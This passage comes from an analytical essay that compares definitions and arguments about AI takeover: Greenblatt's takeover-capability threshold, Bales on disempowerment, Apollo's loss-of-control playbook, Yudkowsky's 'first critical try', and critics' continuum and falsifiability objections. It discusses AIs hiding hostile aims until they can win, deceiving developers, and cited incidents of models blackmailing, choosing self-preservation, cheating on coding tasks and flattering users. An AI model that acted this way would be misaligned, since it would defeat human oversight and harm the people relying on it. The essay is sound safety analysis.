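The commenter asked which plausible interventions would stop China if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground, so other countries could slow it but would find it extremely hard to stop it permanently. Greenblatt seemed to need either to count a delay as success or to treat some very costly interventions as plausible. Greenblatt replied that delay was fine, and that the definition was meant to identify the point when aggressive intervention by many parties might still come too late.

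This leaves open how long the delay has to be. One way to write the revised definition is

$$\min_{i \in I} P(\text{takeover within } h \mid i) > q,$$

where $I$ is the set of plausible interventions, $h$ is the period for which they have to hold off a takeover, and $q$ is the chance of takeover that counts as plausible. Suppose the best intervention leaves a 5% chance of takeover within two years and a 60% chance within twenty. If $q$ is 25%, the AI is not takeover-capable when $h$ is two years, but it is when $h$ is twenty. Nobody in the exchange chose a value for $h$.

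A short period suits Greenblatt's purpose fairly well. Greenblatt thought that making the situation clear to the world would be much less useful once AI was takeover-capable. If an alarm today can delay a takeover by two years, people can use those years to prepare something stronger. But if an intervention works only once, for instance because China moves its data centres underground afterwards, the takeover may just happen two years later.

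The word "potentially" also matters in Greenblatt's last reply, which described intervention as "potentially still too late". If the best intervention works four times out of five, it is *potentially* too late, but most people would still say that it suffices. Choosing a value for $q$ would settle whether it does.

Like the point of no return, this milestone depends on what people can still do, so it can be reversed. If governments learn to shut down data centres in a day instead of a year, an AI that qualified before may no longer qualify, even though nobody has changed it. This is awkward for a company that wants to classify a model permanently, but useful to a government deciding whether to pay for better defences, because those defences can change whether an AI qualifies.

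### When AI gains power and people lose it

These definitions treat a successful takeover as the outcome to prevent but don't specify what people would lose. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates the claim that AIs will gain power from the claim that people will lose it. The paper mostly assumes that AIs will gain a great deal of power and examines what would follow.

Even if AIs seek power, it doesn't follow that people will have less of it. The argument that they must relies on power having a "dual nature", so that whenever one party gains it, another loses it. According to Bales, this equivocates between two kinds of power. Power *over* someone is roughly the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, while power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things by becoming rich, but the patients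 gain it too, by becoming healthy. The usual reason to expect AIs to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it.

Even power over people need not harm them. A good basketball coach tells the players what to do, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales therefore distinguishes three kinds of loss:

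- *Domination.* AIs have illegitimate power over people. The paper concentrates on AIs that use this power, because if AIs became as powerful as it assumes, they would fairly clearly have the ability to control people.
- *Incapacitation.* People lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
- *Disenfranchisement.* Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

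AIs might want to dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Neither motive applies if AIs are so capable that human labour is useless to them and human resistance is harmless. If AIs are too weak, they can't dominate anyone. The argument that AIs would dominate people therefore needs a "Goldilocks zone" in which AIs are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from it. Gradual progress might take AI through this zone, but it might not exist, because any AI able to control people might already be too capable to need them.

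Force also has to work better than trade. An AI that attacks people risks retaliation, and people may have other AIs on their side. It might get the same labour more safely by paying wages, just as nations often do better by trading with their neighbours than by conquering them. Bales allows that AIs could also use economic pressure to control people, but that would require a more complicated argument. Whether force works better than trade depends heavily on who else has AI and what they can do with it, so nobody can find out by testing one AI alone.

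Incapacitation doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because AIs could take the resources people live on without seeking anything from people. But incapacitation is much more likely if some AIs have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For example, a trading system has a broadly scoped goal if it tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, but not if it only tries to give good advice about one trade within the next minute. AIs with modest goals would each need little, but enough of them could still use up the world's resources.

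People could be disenfranchised and still live well. AIs might build a civilisation across the Milky Way and leave humanity most of the Earth's resources, either out of slight concern for people or because people had weapons that made an attack too risky. Humans would then govern Earth but have no say in the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this is disempowerment, since that question is hard to separate from whether the outcome would be bad. Two forecasters who expect this same future could therefore give very different probabilities of disempowerment.

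The paper closes with ten claims that matter for whether people would be *radically* disempowered. Such disempowerment doesn't require all ten to be true, and it wouldn't be certain even if they were. At least four are partly about the AI's surroundings: that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AIs, that a Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AIs will seek power in settings where their gain is someone else's loss.

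Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI. If AIs are radically more capable than people, have broad goals and pursue power without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky envision, then the case that they would disempower humans is relatively strong. But Bales considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled. Progress since 2024 has made the capability assumption much easier to accept. It is weaker evidence about how broad future AIs' goals will be, and little evidence about whether they would do better by force than by trade.

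### The state of vulnerability

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research account for an AI's surroundings by looking at what people let it do. They avoid relying on a list of capabilities because researchers disagree about which ones an AI would need to escape human control, including whether it would have to be able to copy itself, and about the level at which each becomes dangerous. Thresholds for single capabilities also tend to miss dangerous combinations.

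They recommend looking at an AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where people use the AI and what for. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses less risk than the same AI in a targeting system. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account, and permissions are the actions that people have authorised. For instance, an AI may be able to open and read a social media site without having permission to post.

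Society enters a "state of vulnerability" when a highly advanced AI has, or could get for itself, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control once a catalyst occurs. Stix and colleagues compare this to a bomb that needs only a spark. People might create this state by giving an AI more access for commercial or military advantage, or the AI might create it by getting around its restrictions.

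The catalyst is a malfunction, which can be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error unrelated to the AI's goals. The paper's example of a pure malfunction is older GPT models that, when asked about a certain rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead.

The playbook grades harm, from mildest to gravest, as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues count only the last two as loss of control. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Their review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four ended in extinction. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, and extinction is at the top of the scale, at around $550 trillion.

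The scale is supposed to measure both how severe a disaster is and how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for both. A disaster that ends after a day can therefore get the same score as one that does equal damage over decades. They also leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain, so a future in which people live comfortably on Earth while AIs run the galaxy has no obvious place on the scale.

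The state of vulnerability covers both remaining grades, so society counts as vulnerable as soon as an AI could cause the less severe one. An AI that could black out a country for weeks might be enough. A finding that society is vulnerable therefore doesn't show that an AI could take over the world.

### Whether "vulnerable" brings the circle back

The definition of a state of vulnerability requires enough capability and access "to cause" a loss of control, so it fails the test of independence. An observer can't tell that society has entered that state without first judging whether a loss of control would follow. The sentence "If a catalyst occurs in a state of vulnerability, people will lose control" is therefore true by definition.

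That could be a problem because Stix and colleagues use "vulnerable" to name a situation to avoid and also argue that a society in this state is very likely to lose control eventually. They say that even if researchers solved alignment, pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally, and it would be extraordinarily difficult to show in advance that none would.

This argument works only if "catalyst" has the same meaning throughout. If any malfunction counts as a catalyst, then catalysts are almost inevitable, but society is vulnerable only when even a trivial error, such as explaining a word incorrectly, could cause people to lose control of something like a power grid. That should be rare. If only malfunctions serious enough to cause a loss of control count, then vulnerability may be common, but the fact that all software has bugs doesn't show that such a malfunction is bound to occur.

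A defender could reply that even a rare malfunction will happen eventually, which is true if the risk stays constant. With a 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one serious malfunction in a century is 63%. But if engineers halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance would stay below 2% forever. Stix and colleagues point out that the risk changes whenever an AI's abilities or access change, and they call every deployment "a roll of the dice". We would need evidence to know whether the risk rises or falls from one deployment to the next.

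The main recommendation for a vulnerable society is to hold off a loss of control indefinitely, using tests, monitoring, limits on what AIs can do, and emergency plans. This is sensible, but it fits the definition badly. If the safeguards count as part of the surroundings and would contain the AI after a malfunction, then its capabilities and access aren't enough to cause a loss of control, so society isn't vulnerable. If they don't count, a society with excellent safeguards is just as vulnerable as one with none.

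We can avoid these problems by describing the surroundings without the word "enough". Observers could record most of what goes into a judgement of vulnerability separately:

| Part of the surroundings | What an observer could record |
|---|---|
| Access | The accounts, machines and money an AI can use, and what it may do without approval |
| Dependence | Which services would fail if people disconnected the AI, and for how long |
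| Response | How long a company or government takes to disconnect it in a drill |
| Rivals | How well AIs under other people's control perform at the same tasks |
| Physical reach | The robots, weapons and factories that could run without human workers |

None of these entries refers to a catastrophe, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on the record. Other parts are harder to observe, such as what access an AI *could* get for itself, which depends on how well it would do against people trying to stop it. The political will to intervene, which Greenblatt's revised definition relies on, may be even harder to measure, because a government may respond differently to a drill than to a crisis.

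Someone could then define a vulnerable society as one that lets an AI with specified abilities act without approval on systems serving ten million people, and that would need more than a day to disconnect it. This definition could turn out to be a bad guide to danger, because societies that fit it might be safe. The claim that such societies are in danger is a linking claim, and it now covers the surroundings as well as the AI.

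AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk) states the argument it criticizes in a similar way. One premise of that argument is that superhuman AIs with bad goals, "of a scale likely to occur", could take control of the future from humans. This premise takes the surroundings into account, because the scale depends on how many AIs people choose to run. A critic can reject it while accepting that the AIs are superhuman.

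The main drawback of including the surroundings is complexity. Five parts with three levels each already make 243 combinations, and nobody is going to estimate the chance of takeover in all of them. Fixing some of the surroundings in advance, as Greenblatt first did, is therefore reasonable. But Greenblatt assumed a world without rivals, which gives whoever has the AI such an advantage that the AI's own abilities hardly matter. It would be more informative to assume today's defences, or the weakest defences that planners think they might realistically have when the AI arrives.

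## Whether there is a sharp line between safe and lethal capability

Suppose the defences stay the same and only the AI improves. Its chance of succeeding if it tried to seize power might rise over many years, with failed attempts along the way, or it might jump from almost nothing to near certainty between one model and the next. A slow rise would give people much more to learn from. But Yudkowsky argues that in both cases humanity gets only one try at controlling an AI that could kill everyone.

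### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence, because an unaligned AI at that level kills everyone and nobody gets to try again. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from this. He expects that people with unlimited retries would work out within a century which ideas succeed.

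The essay, in MIRI's version, also gives examples of dangerous AI. One is smart enough to build molecular machines and has permission to do so. Another has no permission, but can get onto the internet anyway and pay someone to put the ingredients together. A third can hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. An observer could check much of this without deciding whether everyone would die. But the examples don't share a single level of ability, because an AI that already has permission doesn't need the skill to break out. Even in Yudkowsky's account, then, how capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on how much access people give it.

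*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the problem as a gap between "before", when the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

The book's wording makes success certain by definition but leaves open whether the AI would try. The 2022 wording, taken literally, also makes the attempt certain, because it defines the dangerous level as the one at which an unaligned AI actually kills everyone. By that definition, an unaligned AI that could kill everyone but preferred to trade with them wouldn't count as dangerous. Yudkowsky probably didn't intend this, since he argues separately in the essay that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to get rid of people. The book's wording is better because it doesn't assume the conclusion of that argument.

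### What follows from the definition

If an AI past the line between safe and lethal capability tries to kill everyone, nobody survives to correct the mistake. This is a tautology, but it is useful because it identifies a kind of failure that engineers can't learn from.

Some threats of extinction allow more than one try. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), someone asked whether an asteroid heading for Earth would also give humanity only one try. Another commenter answered that the asteroid sets a time limit. If people see it early enough, they can send a mission to deflect it, watch what happens and send another. But if their only defence is a shield close to Earth, the shield is a critical try, because they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, when failure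 could mean extinction.

Surviving the first critical try doesn't end the danger, because later AIs will be more capable and may need different methods. As with rare malfunctions, the risk accumulates unless it falls quickly enough with each new AI. Suppose the first AI past the line has a 1 in 11 chance of killing everyone, the second has a 1 in 12 chance, and so on down to 1 in 20 for the tenth. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is only 50%, and it keeps falling towards zero as people build more. The risks have to shrink faster than this for long-term survival to be likely, which might happen if each aligned AI helps to align the next.

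The definition leaves open how quickly AI will cross the line, whether methods that worked before the line will still work after it, and whether an AI past it would attack anyone. It would also apply to an AI that took fifty years to become able to kill everyone and then never considered doing so.

Defining a line between safe and lethal capability does not show that any AI will cross it. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) connects the idea to the first point, "if there is one", when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Carlsmith distinguishes cases in which a single AI could take over from cases that involve several. People might be able to prevent any single AI from reaching that position, but preventing AIs from reaching it together would be harder if people used superhuman agents throughout the economy.

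### The continuum objection

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the automation company Mechanize, ask in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* why anyone should expect a sharp distinction between AI before and after it becomes lethal. They describe a large continuum from powerless agents to agents that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody can simply switch it off but it can't easily wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

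Their other example is genetic engineering for intelligence. After many generations it might produce people who could easily defeat everyone else, but there would be plenty of less capable generations to learn from first. They also say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, without needing a single solution to alignment.

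The book's definition allows for the middle of this continuum, since an AI that could resist changes to its goals but couldn't kill everyone would be neither "before" nor "after". Even if an AI's chance of success rises smoothly, there will be a first day when it passes 25%, just as a growing child has a first day of being taller than a metre. Barnett and colleagues are really disputing how much people can learn as AI becomes more capable.

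Some argue that iteration should work unless AI goes *instantaneously* from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity. That condition is too strong, because a transition that took a month wouldn't be instantaneous but might still be too fast for people to notice a problem, understand it and fix it.

Yudkowsky makes this point with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. France left the Ardennes forest less defended because its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would have been enough time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through too quickly for that, and France fell. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another, but France couldn't use what it learned from the first battalion to rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

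One commenter noted that Germany also had only one try at that invasion, and it succeeded, so we can't infer the odds from having only one try. The example does show that a gradual process helps only if people can respond faster than it unfolds. Genetic engineering would give them unusually long to respond, because researchers would have around twenty years to study each generation as it grew up, whereas AI companies release several models a year.

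People can also correct an AI only if it can't stop them. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect the ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA permanently lost contact and couldn't send a fix. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that a repair mechanism doesn't help when the mistake disables the mechanism itself. An AI as hard to switch off as Microsoft might already be hard to fix. But courts and regulators have made Microsoft change its behaviour, so people might still have some influence over an AI they can't switch off.

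### Abilities that arrive at different times

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks that treating takeover as a single event oversimplifies it, because it would require several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, that models will probably acquire at different stages. He also finds the word "takeover" unclear. Taking over North Korea might be enough, since few countries would risk a nuclear war to reverse it. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he similarly predicts that there will be no discrete "AGI moment".

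Whether this makes the line less sharp depends on how the abilities combine. If a takeover requires success at three independent steps, an AI with a 90% chance at two of them and a 2% chance at the third has an overall chance of 1.6%. If its chance at the third step rises to 90%, its overall chance jumps to 73%. The crossing would be more gradual if the AI could use one ability in place of another, such as by persuading a guard to open a door that it couldn't hack. Evaluators who track the abilities separately could at least see which one is missing.

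Barak agrees that once society relies deeply on many AI models, they could cause an arbitrary amount of damage, possibly up to extinction, if they all suddenly turned malicious together. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he expects that, if alignment is failing, people will see AIs cause increasingly large harms well before any of them could kill everyone. He also thinks people could see these failures and still not deal with them.

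Smooth growth in ability doesn't guarantee smooth growth in misbehaviour, however. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which attacks when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days. The developers could try to expose it by tricking it into overestimating its chance by five points. It would then attack on day 18 with a real chance of 18%, so they would be taking a large risk to learn what it wanted.

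Barak objected that this model assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. If several companies run many copies, he expects people to detect some of the attempts. This seems right if the copies judge their chances differently, because the most overconfident copy will probably act early and fail. His point is less reassuring if the copies make nearly identical judgements, or if each is willing to wait for a more capable successor to act.

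Another commenter described a case in which waiting would work well for the AIs. Suppose they can reliably hide their intentions once they reach capability level $X$, but can't take over until they reach a much higher level $Y$. Researchers could then study hostile AIs only below $X$, but their methods would have to keep working up to $Y$. A long, gradual climb from $X$ to $Y$ would provide little evidence about what the AIs want.

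In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to doubt that AIs will hide what they can do. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, he argues, and this training selects strongly against any AI that holds back. So before an AI can build molecular machines, other AIs should visibly do something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument against hidden abilities, but an AI can do impressive work while hiding its aims.

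### Whether what people learn will carry over

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they distrust tests on weaker AI. They imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

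Developers could test a weak AI by trying to convince it that it has a real chance to take over. But this tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled, and an AI that builds a real weapon will understand it better than one that has only been told about one. Researchers might instead learn to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any such prediction depends on an "untested theory of how minds change" when an AI gains that opportunity, especially if the AI has designed its own successors.

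Barak thinks the story of Bob leaves out most of the steps. He expects many Bobs, who start as interns and become senior workers and managers of other Bobs. One might eventually become the actual mayor of a town, then govern a province. For the warning to come too late, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. These gradual promotions make the last step smaller, though governing a province still differs from having a chance to rule the world unopposed.

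The lack of a final test doesn't show that the theory is wrong. As another critic pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI to Newtonian mechanics, which predicts everything from falling objects to most planetary orbits very well but breaks down near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A chance to seize the world is probably a bigger change for an AI than a move to Australia is for a machine, but the analogy doesn't show how much bigger.

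Space missions give mixed evidence too. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that tests on Earth couldn't have fully reproduced those months in space. Barak complains that the book describes accidents like these without mentioning the spacecraft that returned safely, and Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a success on the first try. People achieved it by practising in similar situations with lower stakes. Engineers understood rockets much better than anyone understands AI minds, which favours Yudkowsky, but developers have far more experience with earlier AIs than NASA had with earlier Mars probes.

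Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of often equivocating between the two claims. The 2022 essay allows that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky's defenders say the question was always whether people would learn *enough*. One compared the critics to someone who, when asked whether selling paintings will cover this month's rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money.

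That defence is fair, but it makes the dispute about quantities, which the definition of the line doesn't supply. The philosopher William MacAskill presses this point by asking how anyone can be so confident that all the work before the line will be insufficient. That work could include research by AIs about as capable as people, extra time gained by keeping those AIs under control, and deals made with misaligned AIs.

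*AGI Ruin* offers a rough argument that about half the problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive people, who may then fail to notice these problems. This assumes that deceiving the programmers appears about as early as a typical alignment problem. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that they have already lost if they don't solve it, and can study the other problems if they do. His reply works less well for problems that appear only when an AI has a real chance to win, because solving deception wouldn't let anyone safely test an AI in that situation.

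Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* agrees that people can't safely test what an AI does when it has real opportunities to go rogue. But it is more hopeful about how well other evidence can replace that test. This includes evidence from tools for understanding an AI's internal workings and from very large numbers of behavioural experiments, with other AIs doing much of the labour.

### Width, speed and visibility

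How much people can learn before AI crosses the line depends on the line's width, which is the amount of progress between AI that can cause serious but recoverable harm and AI that would win if it tried to take over. It also depends on how fast AI makes that progress, and on how well people can tell how far AI has come and what it would do.

Width and speed determine how many chances people get to correct their methods. If $w$ is the width, measured in months of progress at today's pace, $v$ is how many times faster than today AI is improving, and $L$ is the number of months needed to find a problem, fix it and check the fix, then

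$$\text{rounds of correction} \approx \frac{w}{vL}.$$

Suppose the width is twelve months of progress at today's pace and a round takes a month and a half. People then get eight rounds at today's pace, but only two if AI improves four times as fast. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, warns that by default such rapid change would leave no time for "slow trial and error".

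But AI could also shorten the rounds. If safety research becomes four times as fast too, people still get eight rounds. Christiano expects AI to greatly accelerate alignment research by the time it can double the overall pace of AI research. Some steps will be hard to speed up, such as waiting to see whether a released model misbehaves in unexpected situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty of finding the line by comparing AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Companies that could see the top might agree to stop below it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky doubts that one company's caution would be enough, because he expects five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability.

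People also have to know what the AI would do. In his 2025 exchange with Barak, Kokotajlo described incidents that would make him more hopeful: an AI schemes against its own company, takes over the company's data centre or wins its leaders' trust, and causes further trouble before people catch it and shut it down. Several such incidents before any AI could succeed would give people chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. Kokotajlo didn't expect them, because he thought progress would be continuous but too fast.

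A fall in visible misbehaviour would be harder to interpret. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expected the observed rate to fall towards zero even if alignment was failing, partly because developers would train away whatever they could see. Other evidence would separate the two sides more clearly:

| Open question | Would support Yudkowsky and Soares | Would support their critics |
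|---|---|---|
| Width | A new model usually beats defences that the previous model almost never beat | Success rates against the same defences rise over many models |
| Speed | Several stronger models arrive before developers can confirm a fix | Developers confirm fixes faster as AI research accelerates |
| Visibility | Auditors find hostile aims in models that had passed every ordinary test | Developers repeatedly catch clumsy power-seeking by weaker models |
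| Carry-over | Safety methods that worked on one generation fail on the next | The same methods keep working on generations they weren't designed for |
| Attack | AIs with real authority abuse it once they think nobody can stop them | AIs in that position keep to their instructions or prefer to trade |

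## Whether the threat models can be tested before a catastrophe

Evidence can settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics only if both sides first say what they expect to see. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have never done this, which makes their theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that today's training methods give AIs preferences very different from ours. Critics who want evidence for this agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. But companies already use these methods, so a correct theory of their effects should also predict something about existing models. If the theory predicts only what superintelligent AI will do, nobody can check it until it is too late for the answer to help.

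Barnett and colleagues think the theory, read naturally, has a consequence that can be tested before a catastrophe, and that the consequence is false. They argue that if training produced alien preferences, people should sometimes catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, because millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers often give it new tools. But people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly aims, because its developers trained it over and over until it behaved that way.

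The charge of circularity is strongest on whether the theory can be tested before a catastrophe. If friendly behaviour counts as evidence against the theory, the behaviour of existing AI systems already casts doubt on it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky and Soares need to specify what evidence would count against it.

Barnett and colleagues add that the two have a history of fitting their theory to results afterwards. The two were writing about alignment long before language models existed, and they predicted neither these models nor how easily developers would get them to act in a friendly way. Whenever new evidence seemed to challenge them, they said their theory had always been compatible with it. They may have been reinterpreting old claims, or the claims may have been vague enough to fit anything. Barnett and colleagues think the result is the same either way, but they don't work through an example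 of a claim that changed, so readers would have to check the older writing themselves.

### Predicting the end without the middle

Barnett had similarly argued in an earlier online discussion that anyone whose model of the world supports sweeping claims about doom should be able to use it to make new predictions about the years beforehand. Another participant gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth. The astronomer may not know the asteroid's colour, but can predict where it will be in the sky next month.

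Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. You can't predict Stockfish's next move, but you can be sure it will beat you at chess. Likewise, nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour.

Barnett objected that many things fixed in chess are open in the case of AI. There might be many AIs on different sides, or AIs that don't aim to win, and "winning" might mean getting more resources than people have rather than killing them.

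We trust the forecast that Stockfish will win because it has already beaten so many people, and physicists know the half-life because they have watched other atoms decay. Endpoints can be more predictable than paths, but in these examples, unlike with an AI catastrophe, people had seen the endpoint before. A better comparison might be Leonardo da Vinci, who inferred that people could fly because birds do, centuries before anyone built an aeroplane. That kind of reasoning supports the claim that AI could become extremely capable, but it doesn't show that such an AI would kill everyone.

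### Six cases of bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from existing models. The online supplement to their book lists six cases, which they say look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 schemed, resorted to blackmail, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
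- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues read the same list as evidence of *human* drives, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that this behaviour is rare in AI, as it is in people.

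The two sides judge the cases against different rival theories. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast alien drives with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, and the cases do count against that theory. They are much weaker evidence for alien drives over human ones, because a model that has learned from human writing could imitate a human villain whatever its drives are. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models noisy evidence because the models learned to imitate people, and the same caution should apply when a model imitates Hitler.

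Developers train AIs to be pleasant and honest, so blackmail or cheating, which happens in spite of the training, is more informative than politeness. Barnett and colleagues compare a friendly AI to a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but we would be foolish to think so without specific evidence. This comparison leaves out the training. If the company had threatened to fire anyone who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be weak evidence of the co-worker's generosity.

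Yudkowsky and Soares cite the six cases as evidence for their theory, which commits them to accepting that the theory would have been less likely if models had never blackmailed or cheated. The theory is therefore testable to some extent. But they haven't said how much a decade without such cases would have lowered their confidence, or how much such a decade still could.

Whether the drives are alien or human may matter less than either side suggests. One reader of the EA Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, probably because of selfish preferences that the rest of us don't share. Another objected to the demand for experiments, arguing that some behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If a person can work out a deceptive strategy that current models can't carry out, this reader said,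 we already have a reason to worry about later models. This seems to show that deception is possible, but not how likely it is. It also implies that weak models will look fine, which an optimist would expect too.

### What it means for a theory to be falsifiable

Kokotajlo thinks that critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". In his view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories, because people can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. If a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI agents to become steadily more capable and to behave well for years, then seeing this happen will not favour either view. During that time, the optimist's theory is as untestable against the pessimist's as the reverse.

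He illustrated this with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone who warns the dog that the fire will grow predicts something different from someone who says it will go out. But until the very end, the person giving the warning predicts the same things as someone who says the fire will grow and somehow not hurt the dog. Kokotajlo complained that many critics first denied that AGI was coming, then accepted that it was, and then dismissed the rest of the pessimists' theory as unfalsifiable.

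Another participant replied that a theory can be empty whatever rival we compare it with, and described three theories to illustrate this. The first implies that the sky is green, the second that it is not green, and the third that it could be green or not. Looking at the sky can refute either of the first two, but not the third.

The participant added that a claim can be unfalsifiable even when its negation is falsifiable. No amount of waiting would refute "Jesus will come again", because the claim gives no date, but his return at any time would refute "Jesus will not come again".

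Kokotajlo answered that single observations rarely refute a theory, and that evidence usually builds up in small steps. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $D$ is a theory that predicts doom, $N$ is a rival that doesn't, and $E$ is what people observe, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid N)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(N)}.$$

The fraction on the far right is how likely the theories were, relative to each other, before the observation. The fraction to its left compares how strongly they predicted what happened. If both theories gave $E$ the same probability, that fraction is 1 and the observation shouldn't change anyone's mind, as in Kokotajlo's case of the pessimist and the optimist.

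The formula also works for a prediction with no date, as long as the person making it gives a rate. If a theory implies a 10% chance of the event each year, then the probability of ten years without it is about 35% if the theory is true and 100% if it is false. Ten such years should therefore cut the odds in favour of the theory by about two thirds. For AI, though, a year counts only if, according to the theory, an AI could have won that year.

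Similarly, suppose the theory that allows both a blue and a green sky gives each a 50% chance. Seeing a blue sky then doubles the odds in favour of the "not green" theory, which predicted blue with certainty. But if the believer refuses to give any probabilities, we can't calculate how much the odds should change, and no colour of sky could count against the believer's theory.

Kokotajlo is right that "unfalsifiable, therefore false" is a bad argument, since the denial of an untestable theory may be equally untestable. Barnett and colleagues therefore can't count the lack of a test in favor of their own view. The other participant is right that a theory can fail before anyone compares it with a rival, if its supporters treat every outcome as compatible with it and give none of them a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares make a clear prediction about the end, and would be wrong if superintelligent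 AIs built with today's methods lived alongside people for a century. For the years before superintelligence, they come close to accepting every outcome, which they could fix by publishing probabilities.

Predictions that AI *can* do something have a similar weakness. One participant read the first post on MIRI's blog, from 2007, and extracted the predictions that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. The participant thought that these had aged very well, but none of them could have failed by any particular date, because a later AI might still have done what earlier ones could not.

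Kokotajlo also separates judging a theory from judging the people who hold it. He argues that we should trust forecasters more if they look for bets and specific predictions on which they differ from everyone else, and less if they avoid them as fortune tellers do. By this standard he rates MIRI above the average intellectual and below some others who work on AI risk. Barnett said he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's own views "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

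### Untestable in principle and untestable in time

A claim is untestable in principle if no observation could ever count against it, as with the tautology "an AI that would take over if it tried would succeed if it tried." A claim is untestable in time if events would settle it only after it was too late to act, as with "the first AI able to defeat humanity will attack, and no earlier AI will give any sign of this."

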